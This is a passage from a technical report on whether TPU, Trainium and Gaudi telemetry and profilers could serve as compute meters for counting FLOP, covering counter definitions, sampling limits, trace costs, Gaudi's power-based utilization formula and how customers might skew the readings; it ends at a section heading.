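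| Matrix-unit cycles | 2²⁵, about 33.6 million | 2²³, about 8.4 million |
| Matrix instructions, if each covers eight rows | 2²², about 4.2 million | 2²⁰, about 1 million |

These are cycles of useful work with the array full, and loading the first block adds a few more. A TPU v5p can split the job across its eight arrays, so each needs 2²² cycles and the chip finishes in about 2.4 milliseconds at its peak rate.

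The predicted instruction counts depend on details that OpenXLA does not specify: which TPU generation the formula describes, whether an instruction on a 256-wide array also covers eight rows, and how the counter treats a core with several arrays. If the counter added up the instructions of all four arrays in a TPU v5p core, the formula could reach 400%.

The lack of information about number format is a more serious gap, as it is for Nvidia's counter. If a TPU v6e's array takes one instruction every eight cycles in both int8 and bf16, each int8 instruction must perform twice as many operations as a bf16 one, and the instruction count alone would not show which format was used.

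The counter also includes work on parts of the array that hold only padding. Jajoo and colleagues report that at least half of Ironwood's matrix unit goes unused in one step of attention when the model's head dimension (the length of the vectors that attention compares) is 128 or 64. At 128, converting each instruction to FLOP at its full size would give about twice the useful FLOP.

The effect is smaller for large matrices. The example in OpenXLA's *Profiling JAX computations with XProf* is a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix multiplication, which takes 250 billion FLOP. Since 5,000 is not a multiple of 128, the array would have to treat two of the three dimensions as 5,120. A count based on instructions should then be about 5% above the compiler's figure.

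### Sixteen thousand counters and few definitions

XProf gives access to more than 16,000 raw hardware counters, according to a Google post from June 2026. The Perf Counters tool lists them in a table, with each counter's name and its value in decimal and hexadecimal. OpenXLA's *Perf Counters* explains that XProf normally clears the counters at the start of a profile and reads them once at the end. The values are therefore totals for the whole profile, not estimates from samples. Like the Utilization Viewer, the Perf Counters tool is so far available only in nightly builds, the daily test versions of the software.

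Anyone with a TPU could check the prediction for count_matmul by running a thousand reference multiplications. On a chip with 128 × 128 arrays, these should raise the total over all arrays by about 4.2 billion. Running a few multiplications of different sizes and formats would settle much of the remaining uncertainty about what the counter measures.

The other counters are much harder to interpret. Many have long internal names, such as those for the TensorCore, which contain the string vf_chip_die0_tc_tcs_tc_misc_tcs_stats_tcs_stats_counters. To record a counter over time, users must find its row number in the table, subtract one and enter the result as its index, according to OpenXLA's *XProf Kernel User Guide*. They must first set the tool to show counters that read zero, which it hides by default, or the index will be wrong.

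Row numbers are a fragile way to identify counters. If a new chip or software release shifted the table by one row, the same setting would collect a different counter, and the readings might still look reasonable.

OpenXLA also provides ready-made groups of counters, but describes TC_COMPUTATION only as "Indices used for compute analysis on TensorCore." The Utilization Viewer's formulas explain a handful of counters, and OpenXLA's guides to these tools define few others. AMD's counter list is terse, but it describes each counter and gives the unit of its matrix-operation counts.

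Google nevertheless ranks hardware registers as "100% Trustworthy" and advises caution with compiler estimates. This is sensible advice for an engineer who writes custom kernels, but a register is only useful to someone who knows what event it records. Part of Google's complaint about static estimates concerns time, which matters less for a compute meter. A static analysis can mark a block of matrix instructions as fully utilized even though the matrix unit spends much of the block waiting for memory. In Google's example, better-timed memory loads cut a matrix multiplication on Ironwood from 125.5 to 88 microseconds. The multiplication takes the same number of FLOP either way, so the compiler's count could be right even where its utilization figure is badly wrong.

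### Continuous snapshots and microsecond readings

Google's March 2026 post *Advanced TPU optimization with XProf* introduced continuous profiling snapshots, which keep recent trace data in a buffer of about 2 gigabytes in the host computer's memory. The buffer holds roughly the last 90 seconds, and new data overwrites the oldest. An engineer who notices a slowdown can save the buffer and see what led up to it.

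To keep a full record, a meter would have to save the buffer at least every 90 seconds. That is 960 snapshots a day, or about 1.9 terabytes per host. The meter could extract the FLOP totals and discard the rest, but it would have to process snapshots as fast as they arrive. It would also need to detect whether part of the trace is missing, which the readings of the chip's trace-drop counters in the snapshots should show.

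Overhead seems to be a minor obstacle. *XProf* (Hundt, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the profiler slows workloads by less than 1% when it monitors thousands of chips. The Google Cloud slides give an overhead below 0.3% for collection on TPU host computers.

In June, Google added kernel profiling, which reads selected counters repeatedly while a kernel runs. Periodic sampling is available on Ironwood and later TPUs. The default interval is 10 milliseconds and the shortest is 1 microsecond. XProf can also take readings when an event occurs, such as the start of a custom kernel, and it supports up to 28 counters per core.

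Five 16-bit counters, each read once per microsecond, produce 10 megabytes per second, or 864 gigabytes a day. Each counter keeps adding between readings, so the difference between two readings includes everything that happened in between, which a brief observation would miss. One reading an hour would therefore give the same total as 3.6 billion, provided that nobody resets the counter and it does not overflow.

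Another 2026 addition to XProf shows *LLO bundles*, the groups of machine instructions that a TPU core issues in each clock cycle, on a timeline. Google's March post contrasts the bundles' utilization figures with static compiler estimates. But the June post explains that markers on the chip record when a region of bundles executes, while the utilization of each unit within the region comes from static analysis. The utilization figures have the same limits as those in the operation tables.

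The user controls this profiling. A JAX program (JAX is Google's framework for writing models) must start the profiler itself or open a connection through which XProf can start it, so a user who did not want a record could leave out one line of code. OpenXLA's *Advanced Profiler Options* lists settings that switch the TPU's performance counters on or off and limit how many chips XProf profiles. For a compute meter, the user would have to be unable to change these settings, as with AMD's definitions file.

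### Ten microseconds in every second

The TPU Monitoring Library works without a profiling session. It comes with LibTPU, the software package that a program needs to use the chip, and refreshes its readings once a second. According to Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library*, duty_cycle_pct is the share of a user-adjustable period, by default the past five seconds, in which the chip was processing. It is calculated from the cycles the chip spent on HLO programs. The figure covers the whole period but counts any program as activity.

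Google Cloud's *Monitor with tpu-info CLI* gives an example in which all four TPU v6e chips have a duty cycle of 100% but TensorCore utilization between 13.6% and 14.8%. If TensorCore utilization is a share of peak throughput, multiplying the peak by the duty cycle would overstate the chips' actual throughput about sevenfold.

It is unclear whether tensorcore_util is a share of peak throughput. Google Cloud describes it as "the percentage of operations that are part of the TensorCore operations". Taken literally, this should be close to 100% for most models, since the TensorCore does nearly all of their arithmetic. *TPU-TOP*, a dashboard from outside Google that displays the same metric, describes it as the share of peak matrix-multiplication capacity in use while the chip is active, which fits the example better. By that definition, 14% on a TPU v6e would mean about 130 trillion FLOP/s in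 bf16. By Google Cloud's, the percentage cannot be converted to FLOP.

The library samples the metric for only 10 microseconds of each second, and users cannot change the rate. Each chip is therefore sampled for 0.001% of the time, or 0.864 seconds a day. A single reference multiplication takes about 1.2 milliseconds on a TPU v6e at peak speed, so a sample has about a 0.12% chance of overlapping with it. A test of the metric would have to repeat the multiplication for minutes.

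Such sparse sampling can still estimate a long job's utilization well if the samples are independent. Suppose the true utilization is 40% and each sample finds the matrix units either fully busy or fully idle, which is the worst case for accuracy. With n samples, the standard error (the typical distance between the sampled average and the true one) is then √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ n).

| Period, one chip | Samples | Standard error, percentage points |
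|---|---|---|
| Minute | 60 | 6.3 |
| Hour | 3,600 | 0.8 |
| Day | 86,400 | 0.17 |

An error of 0.17 percentage points on 40% is a relative error of less than half a percent. That is smaller than the padding error in the 5000 × 5000 example, so the low sampling rate alone would not disqualify the metric.

The assumption of independence is much shakier, because a training job repeats nearly the same step and the library samples at a fixed rate. Suppose each step takes exactly half a second, with 0.2 seconds of matrix work followed by 0.3 seconds of communication. True utilization is 40%, but every sample falls at the same point in the step, so the metric stays at either 100% or 0% for the whole job.

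Real steps are rarely so exact, but a near match can also make the average inaccurate. If the step lasts 0.5001 seconds, the sampling point moves through it by 0.2 milliseconds each second and takes about 42 minutes to cover the whole step. The average for an hour could be from 28% to 56%, depending on where the sampling point starts. Over a day the error shrinks to less than one percentage point, and irregular steps would shrink it faster.

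Averaging over many chips may not help either. The chips in a large training job go through each step together, so if the library also samples them at the same moment, a thousand chips give little more information than one. Sampling at random moments would remove the problem, but Google Cloud describes a fixed rate and mentions no randomization.

A fixed rate also makes the metric easier to cheat. A user who knew when the samples fell could pause the matrix units for 10 microseconds in each second and lose only 0.001% of the chip's speed. The user could find the right moment by shifting the pause a little at a time and watching the reading, which the library shows to anyone who runs a job. Even a less precisely timed pause of a millisecond would reduce the chip's speed by only 0.1%. One advantage of the metric for a meter is that Google's telemetry agent can read it over the chip's PCIe connection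 to the host whether or not a job is running, according to Chatterjee and Nasiri's *Stop Training Blind*.

### Identifying the program

The library includes a debugging module, TPU-Z, that could support a different kind of meter. It takes a snapshot of every core, recording a fingerprint of the program on it, the program's current position and a run ID for that execution. Engineers use it to find out why a job has stopped. TPU-Z does not count operations, but the compiler has a FLOP figure for each program. A meter with a count of runs for each fingerprint could multiply that count by the program's FLOP figure.

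The library reports the average and several percentiles of program execution time, but not how many executions these cover. Occasional snapshots would miss short programs. If run IDs increase by one with every execution, two snapshots would be enough to count the runs between them, but Google Cloud does not say whether the IDs work this way.

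## AWS Trainium: several FLOP counts from one chip

The standard FLOP reading on Amazon's Trainium chips may already come from multiplying each program's FLOP by its number of runs, which is only a possible design for a meter on a TPU. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers monitoring tools that report a FLOP rate continuously and a profiler that derives several FLOP totals from a record of the chip's instructions. AWS publishes a formula for each of the profiler's totals but explains much less about the continuous rate.

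A Trainium chip contains several cores called NeuronCores. Each core has a Tensor Engine, a 128 × 128 systolic array that multiplies matrices, and other engines for vector arithmetic, activation functions and custom code. AWS's compiler translates a model into instructions for these engines and stores them in a file that AWS's *Neuron Explorer Glossary* calls a NEFF. The Neuron Runtime, a library on the host computer, loads the file and starts each execution.

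### The always-on FLOP rate

The main telemetry tool is neuron-monitor, a command-line program that reports on every running Neuron application, by default every five seconds. For each core in use, it gives a utilization percentage and a flops figure, which AWS's *Neuron Monitor User Guide* defines as the number of floating-point operations per second during the captured period. A second tool, neuron-top, displays readings interactively, and the *Neuron Top User Guide* recommends neuron-monitor for automated use. According to the *Neuron Driver Release Notes*, version 2.12.11.0 of the driver, from August 2023, added a file named flop_count to sysfs, the part of Linux where drivers publish readings.

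To calculate total FLOP, a meter would multiply each reported rate by the actual length of its reporting period and add up the results. Each report includes this length, which differs slightly from the configured length. One reference multiplication on one core should appear in a five-second period as about 220 billion FLOP/s, and a thousand of them should add 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to the total.

The meter would miss any work done while neuron-monitor was off. If flop_count is a running total, as its name suggests, it would include that work unless something reset it.

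The utilization percentage is a poor substitute for the FLOP rate, since AWS defines it only as "NeuronCore utilization". On Trainium2, software can treat two physical cores as one logical core. AWS's sample output shows a logical core at 42.01% and its two physical cores at 21.01% and 63.01%, so the logical core's figure appears to be their average. The FLOP rate is available only for the logical core.

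### Probably a compiler figure

A FLOP rate could come from a counter in the Tensor Engine, or the runtime could add the compiler's FLOP figure for a program to a running total each time the program finishes. Neither the neuron-monitor guide nor the driver's release notes explain which method AWS uses. The evidence favors the compiler figure, but it is indirect.

AWS introduced the reading in February 2023 as "model FLOPS", and a month later neuron-top began to show "effective FLOPs", according to AWS's *Neuron System Tools*. Both names suggest a count of the arithmetic in the model's definition, without the extra instructions that the compiler inserts.

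The runtime also has counters that software can increase by calling a function with the amount to add. According to AWS's *neuron_ds.h*, a reference page for programmers, each core's counters are kept in shared memory, where other processes can read them. The runtime could add 2⁴⁰ to a counter after each reference multiplication. But the page doesn't name a FLOP counter, so it is a guess that neuron-monitor's figure comes from one of these counters.

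If the guess is right, the reading has two weaknesses as a basis for a compute meter. First, the process that runs the model can write to the shared memory, which other processes can only read, so a customer could alter the runtime to add only half the true amount to the counter. Second, the counters hold 64-bit values. A 128 × 128 array at Trainium2's base clock of 1.2 GHz performs about 39 trillion FLOP/s, which would fill a 64-bit FLOP counter in a little over five days, so a meter would need to read it more often than that.

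Two readings that AWS added to the driver in May 2025 could help expose crude tampering. One gives each chip's minimum, maximum and average power over the past minute, as a percentage of its maximum power. The other gives the time between the start and end of the current execution. A chip that ran close to full power for hours and reported almost no FLOP would be worth inspecting.

### FLOP totals from the instruction trace

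Neuron Explorer is AWS's current profiler and replaces Neuron Profiler and Profiler 2.0, which AWS no longer supports. It produces *device profiles*, which list the instructions that ran on a core with their start and end times, and *system profiles*, which list events on the host, such as the start of each NEFF execution.

Explorer combines the device trace with the NEFF and writes the results to tables. AWS's *Profile Parquet Schema Reference* defines every field in them. The definitions below are from schema version 12.0.1, released with version 2.33.0 of the Neuron software. Users can print the definitions for their installed version, which would help a meter's operator notice changes between releases.

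The main FLOP totals cover only the Tensor Engine:

| Field | Definition |
|---|---|
| model_flops | 2 × the MACs in the compiler's HLO graph |
| hardware_flops | sum of 2 × active rows × active columns × elements, over all matrix multiplications |
| transpose_flops | the part of hardware_flops that comes from instructions labeled as transposes |
| adjusted_hardware_flops | hardware_flops, weighted by number format |

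AWS's compiler, like Google's, represents a model as a graph of HLO operations, and model_flops is a static estimate from that graph. The other three FLOP counts are runtime counts, which Explorer calculates from instructions in the trace rather than reading totals from a register on the chip.

The formula for hardware_flops counts FLOP more accurately for small matrices than the TPU's instruction counter. An instruction that uses 8 of the array's 128 rows contributes 8 rows' worth of FLOP, while a TPU count converted on the assumption of a full array would include all 128. For a 5,000 × 5,000 multiplication, the AWS formula should give exactly 250 billion FLOP, provided the compiler does not pad the matrices with zeros to reach a convenient size. If it does, the rows of zeros presumably count as active, which would explain why AWS lists padding among the operations that hardware utilization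 includes.

The same names can have different meanings in the charts that AWS's *Summary Viewer* describes. There, model_flops and transpose_flops are percentages of the Tensor Engine's capacity, and active_flops is the capacity wasted while the engine was active.

### The reference multiplication in 65,536 instructions

The size of a matrix instruction follows from limits listed in *Neuron Learning Notes* (2026), a set of personal notes on programming the chip. The Tensor Engine holds a block of up to 128 × 128 numbers from one matrix, and a block of up to 128 × 512 numbers from the other matrix moves through it. A full-size instruction therefore performs:

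2 × 128 × 128 × 512 = 2²⁴ FLOP, or about 16.8 million

The 8192 × 8192 matrix that stays in place divides into 64 × 64 blocks, each 128 × 128. The chip multiplies each one by 16 blocks of 512 columns from the other matrix, which is the same size. That takes 64 × 64 × 16 = 65,536 (2¹⁶) instructions of 2²⁴ FLOP each, for the expected total of 2⁴⁰ FLOP.

Explorer reports the number of matrix instructions separately, so an inspector could check both figures. If the compiler used blocks of 256 columns, the instruction count would double to 131,072, with 2²³ FLOP per instruction, and hardware_flops would stay the same.

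The FLOP counts differ when the compiler adds transposes, which swap a matrix's rows and columns. It adds them when data isn't stored in the orientation the Tensor Engine needs. The engine can transpose data by multiplying it by an identity matrix. This only rearranges the numbers, but the engine does as much work as for any other matrix multiplication of the same size.

Suppose one input to the reference multiplication needs transposing. It has 4,096 blocks of 128 × 128, and transposing each block takes 2 × 128³ = 2²² FLOP, so transposing the whole matrix takes 2³⁴ FLOP, or 1.6% of the useful work. If the compiler does not keep the transposed blocks and uses each one 16 times, it has to transpose each block 16 times. The transposes then take 2³⁸ FLOP, a quarter of the useful work.

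| Trillion FLOP | No transposes | Each block transposed once | Each block transposed 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| model_flops | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| transpose_flops | 0 | 0.017 | 0.275 |
| hardware_flops | 1.100 | 1.117 | 1.374 |
| Transposes' share of hardware_flops | 0% | 1.5% | 20% |

The last column is an example of poor compilation. Explorer recommends a change of memory layout once transposes exceed 10% of hardware FLOP.

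Subtracting transpose_flops from hardware_flops gives model_flops in all three cases, but it may not for real programs. AWS notes that the compiler also uses matrix instructions for *partition broadcasts*, which copy data across the engine's parallel lanes. These count towards hardware_flops, but the definition of transpose_flops covers only transposes, so the result would still include the broadcasts.

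The subtraction also relies on a label in the compiled program's debug information. Explorer counts an instruction as a transpose if its type is listed there as "TRANSPOSE". Someone who could relabel ordinary multiplications as transposes could therefore exclude useful work from the result. A meter could avoid this by using hardware_flops, but it would then count the compiler's data movement toward the user's total.

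### Weights for number formats

The fourth total, adjusted_hardware_flops, converts operations to their bf16 equivalent in chip time, much as XProf's normalized rate does for TPUs. AWS publishes the multipliers:

| Inputs | Multiplier | Adjusted count for 2⁴⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| bf16, FP16, TF32 | 1 | 2⁴⁰ |
| FP32 | 4 | 2⁴² |
| FP8 or 8-bit integers on both sides, Trainium2 and Trainium3 | 0.5 | 2³⁹ |
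| FP8 or 8-bit integers with a higher-precision input, Trainium2 and Trainium3 | 1 | 2⁴⁰ |
| FP8 on the first Trainium | 1 | 2⁴⁰ |
| MXFP8, MXFP4 on Trainium3 | 0.25 | 2³⁸ |

(TF32 is a shortened form of FP32. The MX formats store a shared scale for each small group of numbers.)

An FP32 multiplication counts four times because it occupies the array four times as long. Billing based on this adjusted total would charge a user 16 times as much for an FP32 multiplication as for an MXFP4 multiplication of the same size. A regulation with a FLOP threshold would need to use the unadjusted `hardware_flops` instead. That field appears to include 8-bit integer operations, since AWS gives them a multiplier.

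The trace records the data type of each instruction's inputs, so a regulator could also apply its own weights.

AWS's own utilization figures are hard to compare because some use the raw FLOP count and others use the adjusted one. Hardware utilization (HFU) divides the raw count by a peak rate of 2 × the number of cells in the array × the clock speed. On a Trainium2 running FP8 at twice the bf16 rate, the result could reach 200%, yet AWS gives the field's range as 0 to 1. ProfilerMFU uses the adjusted count, but AWS's *Neuron Explorer Troubleshooting & FAQs* warns that it does not match the MFU in Explorer and is closer to HFU.

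### Two MFU figures, and a zero for hand-written kernels

Explorer calculates MFU in two ways:

MFU (HLO) = model_flops ÷ (peak FLOP/s × total time)

MFU (instruction) = (hardware_flops − transpose_flops) ÷ (peak FLOP/s × total time)

HFU uses all of hardware_flops in the same formula. In the example with repeated transposes, if nothing else delayed the array, HFU would be 100% and both MFU figures would be 80%.

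AWS's MFU probably differs from the MFU that model developers quote, which excludes recomputation. If a training program uses recomputation, the repeated multiplications are normally part of the graph that the compiler receives, so model_flops would include them. An AWS MFU may therefore be closer to another vendor's HFU. AWS's own HFU also counts the compiler's data movement.

AWS states that MFU (HLO) is 0 for kernels written in NKI, its interface for programming the engines directly. These kernels reach the chip without the HLO statistics from which Explorer takes model_flops. Their instructions still appear in the trace, so Explorer should report a hardware_flops of 2⁴⁰ and a normal MFU (instruction) for a reference multiplication written in NKI. Google gives a similar warning about custom kernels on TPUs.

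This gap is likely to grow as developers tune their programs. Explorer recommends writing more NKI code when it accounts for less than half of the instructions on one of the main engines. If developers followed that advice, the compiler's statistics would omit more of the model's arithmetic, and a meter that relied on model_flops would undercount it.

A tester could also use NKI to find out where neuron-monitor's figure comes from, by running the reference multiplication once through the compiler and once as an NKI kernel, then comparing the FLOP rates. A reading of zero for the NKI version would be strong evidence that the figure comes from the compiler's statistics. If both readings were above zero, the tester could force the compiler to add transposes. If the reading then rose, that would suggest that the chip counts its instructions.

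A zero in Explorer can also mean that the Tensor Engine was only transposing data or loading weights. The summary page shows a third field, mfu_estimated_percent, which AWS's schema defines by the MACs in the model. But according to AWS's troubleshooting page, this MFU counts matrix-multiplication instructions and reads 0 if the engine is only transposing or loading. Since hardware_flops includes transposes, it can be above zero both for a hand-written kernel and for a program that only transposed data. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to subtract transpose_flops from hardware_flops, or look at MFU (instruction), which uses that difference.

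Most fields whose names end in "_percent" hold fractions, so a value of 0.378 means 37.8%. Explorer multiplies them by 100 on screen, but the exported tables keep the fractions.

### What the trace costs and what it can miss

AWS says device profiling barely slows execution because the hardware supports it. Profiling reserves about 5 GB of memory on Trainium2 and Trainium3, which is about 5% of the 103 GB per chip shown in AWS's sample output for a Trainium2, if the reservation applies to the whole chip. Most of the overhead comes from moving the trace to the host and saving it. System profiling alone adds less than 2% to the host processor's load.

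Trace size is a bigger obstacle to continuous use. A trace grows with every instruction, whereas a counter stays the same size. AWS warns that Explorer may fail to process trace files above 5 GB. If each matrix instruction took only 16 bytes, a 5 GB file would hold about 4,800 reference multiplications, or a little over two minutes of uninterrupted work for one core at 1.2 GHz. Recording memory transfers and the other engines' instructions would fill the file sooner.

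Explorer has a lighter mode, which records only the first execution of each NEFF on each core. On its own this would be nearly useless as a meter, because a training job runs the same program many thousands of times. But the system profile lists how many times each program ran. A meter could take hardware_flops from one traced execution and multiply it by the number of runs:

total FLOP = sum over programs of (hardware_flops for one execution × number of executions)

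This method is a more complete version of the one that TPU-Z's snapshots might allow on Google's chips, and it would also work for NKI kernels. It is accurate only if every execution of a program does the same amount of work, which wouldn't be true of a program with a variable-length loop. neuron-monitor also reports completed executions, but only for the application as a whole, so its count can't be broken down by program when an application runs several.

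The number of runs can also be wrong, because the system profile can lose events. By default, its buffer holds a million events per core, and when it is full, new events overwrite the oldest. Explorer displays a warning with the number of events dropped. A meter would have to empty the buffer before it fills, or treat the warning as a sign of a gap in its records. In 2025, AWS fixed a crash in system profiles of long-running workloads.

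The lighter mode doesn't suit PyTorch models run one operation at a time, which may produce hundreds of small NEFFs, or servers that run continuously to answer users' requests. For both, AWS recommends *session* mode, which records all activity on the chip, so the volume of data is again a problem.

AWS's list of known faults includes several that could affect a FLOP total:

- Tensor Engine events are missing from the profiles of certain workloads. AWS suggests recapturing with the latest version.
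- Older versions of Explorer show some newer instructions as "unknown".
- Explorer can fail on jobs that divide their chips into several groups running different programs.

Other faults concern data movement. For example, Explorer sometimes shows the same memory transfer twice on the timeline, or reports twice the true size for some exchanges between cores. Neither fault should change a count of matrix operations.

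Missing Tensor Engine events are the most serious for a meter, because the remaining instructions would still add up to a plausible total. For compiled programs, hardware_flops should never be smaller than model_flops, so a lower value would be a sign of lost events. This check does not work for NKI kernels, because their model_flops is zero.

An inspector would also need to know that a profile came from a real chip, because Explorer can process output from two simulators into the same kinds of table. A capture-type field distinguishes simulator profiles from hardware ones. The customer normally starts the profiler, through a runtime setting or PyTorch's own profiler, and holds the resulting files. A meter would need an independent way to obtain those files, perhaps from AWS, which owns the machines.

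## Intel Gaudi: profiler counters and a utilization figure

The Linux driver for Intel's Gaudi 2 accelerator calculates the chip's utilization percentage from its power draw, not from its busy time or operation count. Intel's guide wrongly describes the figure as a measure of busy time. Intel's guide to configuring the Gaudi profiler doesn't name a counter for matrix operations, so a compute meter has less data to use than it does on AMD's or Amazon's chips.

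A Gaudi chip combines a few large matrix units, called MMEs, with many programmable vector cores, called TPCs. Habana Labs, which designed Gaudi and was bought by Intel in 2019, lists four MMEs and 25 TPCs in its driver's header file for Gaudi 2, including two TPCs that can replace faulty ones. The MMEs would do nearly all the arithmetic in the reference multiplication.

### A product line near its end

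Intel still sells Gaudi 3 and supports Gaudi 2, according to *Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap* (Peddie, 2026), but its plans have moved to GPUs. Its next product is Crescent Island, a GPU for running trained models, now named Intel GPU D-Series (Killian, 2026, *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast*). Intel's slides on the chip, *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026), leave Gaudi out of the company's accelerator portfolio. They describe 32 cores with eight matrix engines each, a very different design from Gaudi's, so a meter built for Gaudi would probably need replacing.

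Intel keeps updating Gaudi's software. Version 1.24.2 consists mainly of security fixes and support for newer operating platforms, according to Intel's *Release Notes*. Support in the standard Linux kernel is weaker. A 2024 copy of Habana Labs' driver source for the kernel recognizes the first Gaudi and several versions of Gaudi 2, but has no entry for Gaudi 3. Fudzilla's *Intel bins its open-source Gaudi user-space code* (2025) reports that Intel published kernel code for Gaudi 3 only in late November 2025, too late for Linux 6.19. By then Intel had stopped maintaining the open-source code that programs use to communicate with the driver. An inspector checking how a Gaudi 3 reading is produced would therefore have less public code to examine.

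### Three ways to read the same few figures

Administrators mostly use hl-smi, a command-line tool that prints temperature, memory use, power draw, errors and utilization for each chip. It can repeat the readings at an interval the user chooses, with a default of five seconds.

Programs can get similar readings from HLML, Intel's management library. Intel's *Per Device APIs* describes one utilization figure for the whole chip, another for a process over the past second, and separate clock speeds for the MMEs and the TPCs. The MME clock speed would help a meter calculate the highest possible FLOP rate. To calculate the actual rate, the meter would also need the number of cycles the MMEs spent multiplying and how much of each array they used.

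For continuous monitoring, Intel offers an exporter for Prometheus, a system that stores readings over time. Dell's *Intel Gaudi metrics collected by the Prometheus exporter* lists utilization, power, energy, memory, temperature and data traffic to the host, none of which is an operation count.

### The profiler and its missing list of events

The Gaudi profiler records a hardware trace. The user chooses settings with hl-prof-config, sets the environment variable HABANA_PROFILE to 1, and runs the program without changing its code. The profiler writes a file that users can view as a timeline of software calls and hardware events.

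By default, the hardware trace covers only the first two launches of a *graph*, a compiled set of operations that the chip executes together. A training job may launch graphs many thousands of times, so the default trace would miss almost all of them. Users can instead select a range, such as the 50th to the 100th launch, or trace the chip for as long as the program holds it. Intel recommends this last option, and its example reserves 256 MB of the chip's memory as a buffer. Intel also warns that Python programs sometimes exit abruptly, which can prevent the profiler from capturing the trace.

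Another mode collects a trace after every launch. Intel's *Profiling Tips and Tricks* explains that each launch then waits for the previous one to finish. The profiler therefore changes the schedule it is meant to record, a drawback it shares with AMD's dispatch counting.

A meter that traced the chip all the time might also prevent engineers from using the profiler. The driver has a debug mode that controls the chip's tracing hardware, and it rejects a request to enter this mode if the chip is already in it. The profiler probably relies on this mode.

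Intel describes the profiler's output as diagnostic information about core utilization. Intel's *Configuration* covers when to start and stop a trace and how large to make the buffer, and refers users to hl-prof-config for other options. It doesn't name any counter events. Gaudi may well have a counter for matrix operations, but an outsider can't use this guide to predict its reading for the reference multiplication, whereas AMD's documentation makes such a prediction possible.

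Combining the trace with matrix sizes from the compiled program might give a FLOP total like XProf's on TPUs, but that total would depend on the compiler in the same way.

### How the driver turns watts into a percentage

Intel's *System Management Interface Tool (hl-smi)* describes utilization as a check on whether "any of the available HW components was busy" over 1,000 milliseconds. The driver worked roughly this way until March 2021. It recorded when a job reached an idle chip and when the last job finished, then calculated a duty cycle by dividing the busy time by a period of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds.

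Elbaz (2021) replaced this method in *habanalabs* with one based on power. Elbaz justifies the change in the patch by stating that relative power consumption is proportional to the chip's "true utilization", but includes no measurements to support this. The description in Intel's guide is probably left over from the older method.

The new calculation is in a function called hl_device_utilization, which the 2024 copy of the driver still contains. The function asks the chip's firmware for the current power draw. If the answer is below the idle wattage or above the maximum, the function substitutes the nearer of the two. It then calculates:

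utilization = 100 × (current power − idle power) ÷ (maximum power − idle power)

and drops any fraction. The idle power is a constant in the driver, while the maximum is the chip's current power limit.

For the mezzanine version of the first Gaudi, which mounts flat on a server board, the driver uses an idle power of 60 watts and a default maximum of 350. A chip drawing 205 watts is 145 watts above idle, half of the 290-watt range, so the driver reports 50% utilization. The reading would be the same whether those 145 watts went into multiplying matrices, moving data through memory or communicating with other chips.

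The percentage also depends heavily on the two constants. The table shows the percentage for a chip drawing 180 watts in five cases. The 250-watt and 600-watt limits are assumptions for the example, and the other wattages come from the driver.

| Chip and setting | Idle power, watts | Maximum power, watts | Reported utilization at 180 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Gaudi, PCI card | 60 | 200 | 85% |
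| First Gaudi, mezzanine card | 60 | 350 | 41% |
| The same card in secured mode | 97 | 350 | 32% |
| Mezzanine card limited to 250 watts | 60 | 250 | 63% |
| Gaudi 2 with a 600-watt limit | 60 | 600 | 22% |

The 97-watt figure in the third row is a correction. In secured mode, the first Gaudi can't switch off the clock signal to idle parts, so it draws more power when idle. Gabbay, in *habanalabs/gaudi*, noted that idle chips in this mode were showing 12–15% utilization. By the formula, they were drawing roughly 95 to 106 watts. Raising the idle constant to 97 watts removed most of that false reading, though a chip at the top of the range would still show 3%. Similar errors could appear whenever a chip's idle power differs from the constant, for example because the chip is hotter than usual.

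### A power limit that changes the reading

The driver's formula originally used a fixed maximum, so it ignored any new value that administrators set through sysfs. Tayar corrected this in February 2022. The Linux kernel documentation's *sysfs driver habanalabs* describes the setting, and HLML has had a function for it since version 1.19, according to Intel's *Release Notes v1.19*.

The change is useful to an engineer who wants to know how close a chip is to its limit, but it also lets an administrator change the reported utilization without changing the work, by changing the power limit. A mezzanine card drawing 205 watts shows 50% utilization with a limit of 350 watts and 76% with a limit of 250. A higher limit would lower the reading, if the chip accepted one. Intel restricts the setting somewhat, since the power-limit option in hl-smi works only when security is disabled.

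Lowering the power limit far enough also slows the chip. A card that would draw 350 watts at full speed has to run more slowly to stay within a 250-watt limit, yet the driver would report 100% utilization when the card draws 250 watts. A fleet of power-limited chips could therefore look fully used while doing considerably less arithmetic than its rated speed suggests.

A meter would do better to record power in watts, which hl-smi also reports, instead of the percentage. The percentage adds no information and loses some through rounding.

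The formula is easy to test because hl-smi displays all the necessary figures together. A user guide by NHR@KIT, a computing center in Karlsruhe, reproduces its output for a Gaudi 2 with driver version 1.19.1, showing power use and the power limit next to utilization. A user could subtract 60 watts from each power figure, divide, and compare the result with the displayed percentage. This would also show whether the driver that Intel distributes, which has its own version numbers, behaves like the one in the Linux kernel. Another good test would be to run a program that keeps one small part of the chip busy for several seconds. Utilization should read close to 100% if it measures busy time, but stay low if it is based on power.

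### Gaudi 2, Gaudi 3 and the current driver

The power formula still appears to be in use for Gaudi 2. A copy of the driver's header file from April 2026 still sets the idle power at 60 watts. Newer chips may get their maximum power value from a different source. In a separate change to the *habanalabs* driver, Tayar explained that future chips would store this value in a small memory on the device, where firmware would read it. The formula would stay the same.

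Much less is certain about Gaudi 3. According to Intel's *Release Notes v1.20*, its firmware can report utilization itself, in a group of performance readings added in that software version. A sample in Intel's *hl_smi_async Tool* shows a Gaudi 3 drawing 178 watts from its 54-volt supply and 14 watts from its 12-volt supply, 192 in total, with a utilization of 0.

The Gaudi 2 formula with a 60-watt idle constant can't produce this 0% reading. The chip drew 132 watts more than that constant, so its power limit would have to exceed 13,000 watts for the percentage to round down to zero. With a plausible limit of 900 watts, the formula would give 15%.

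There are at least three possible explanations for the zero. Gaudi 3 may use the same formula with an idle constant of 192 watts or more. It may have gone back to measuring busy time. Or the zero may be a placeholder, since the chip had been running for only about 36 seconds and Intel warns that some fields are invalid before the driver has started. Intel restricts access to the document that fully describes these readings. Until someone compares power and utilization on a working Gaudi 3, it would be a mistake to treat its percentage as equivalent to Gaudi 2's.

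### What power can stand in for

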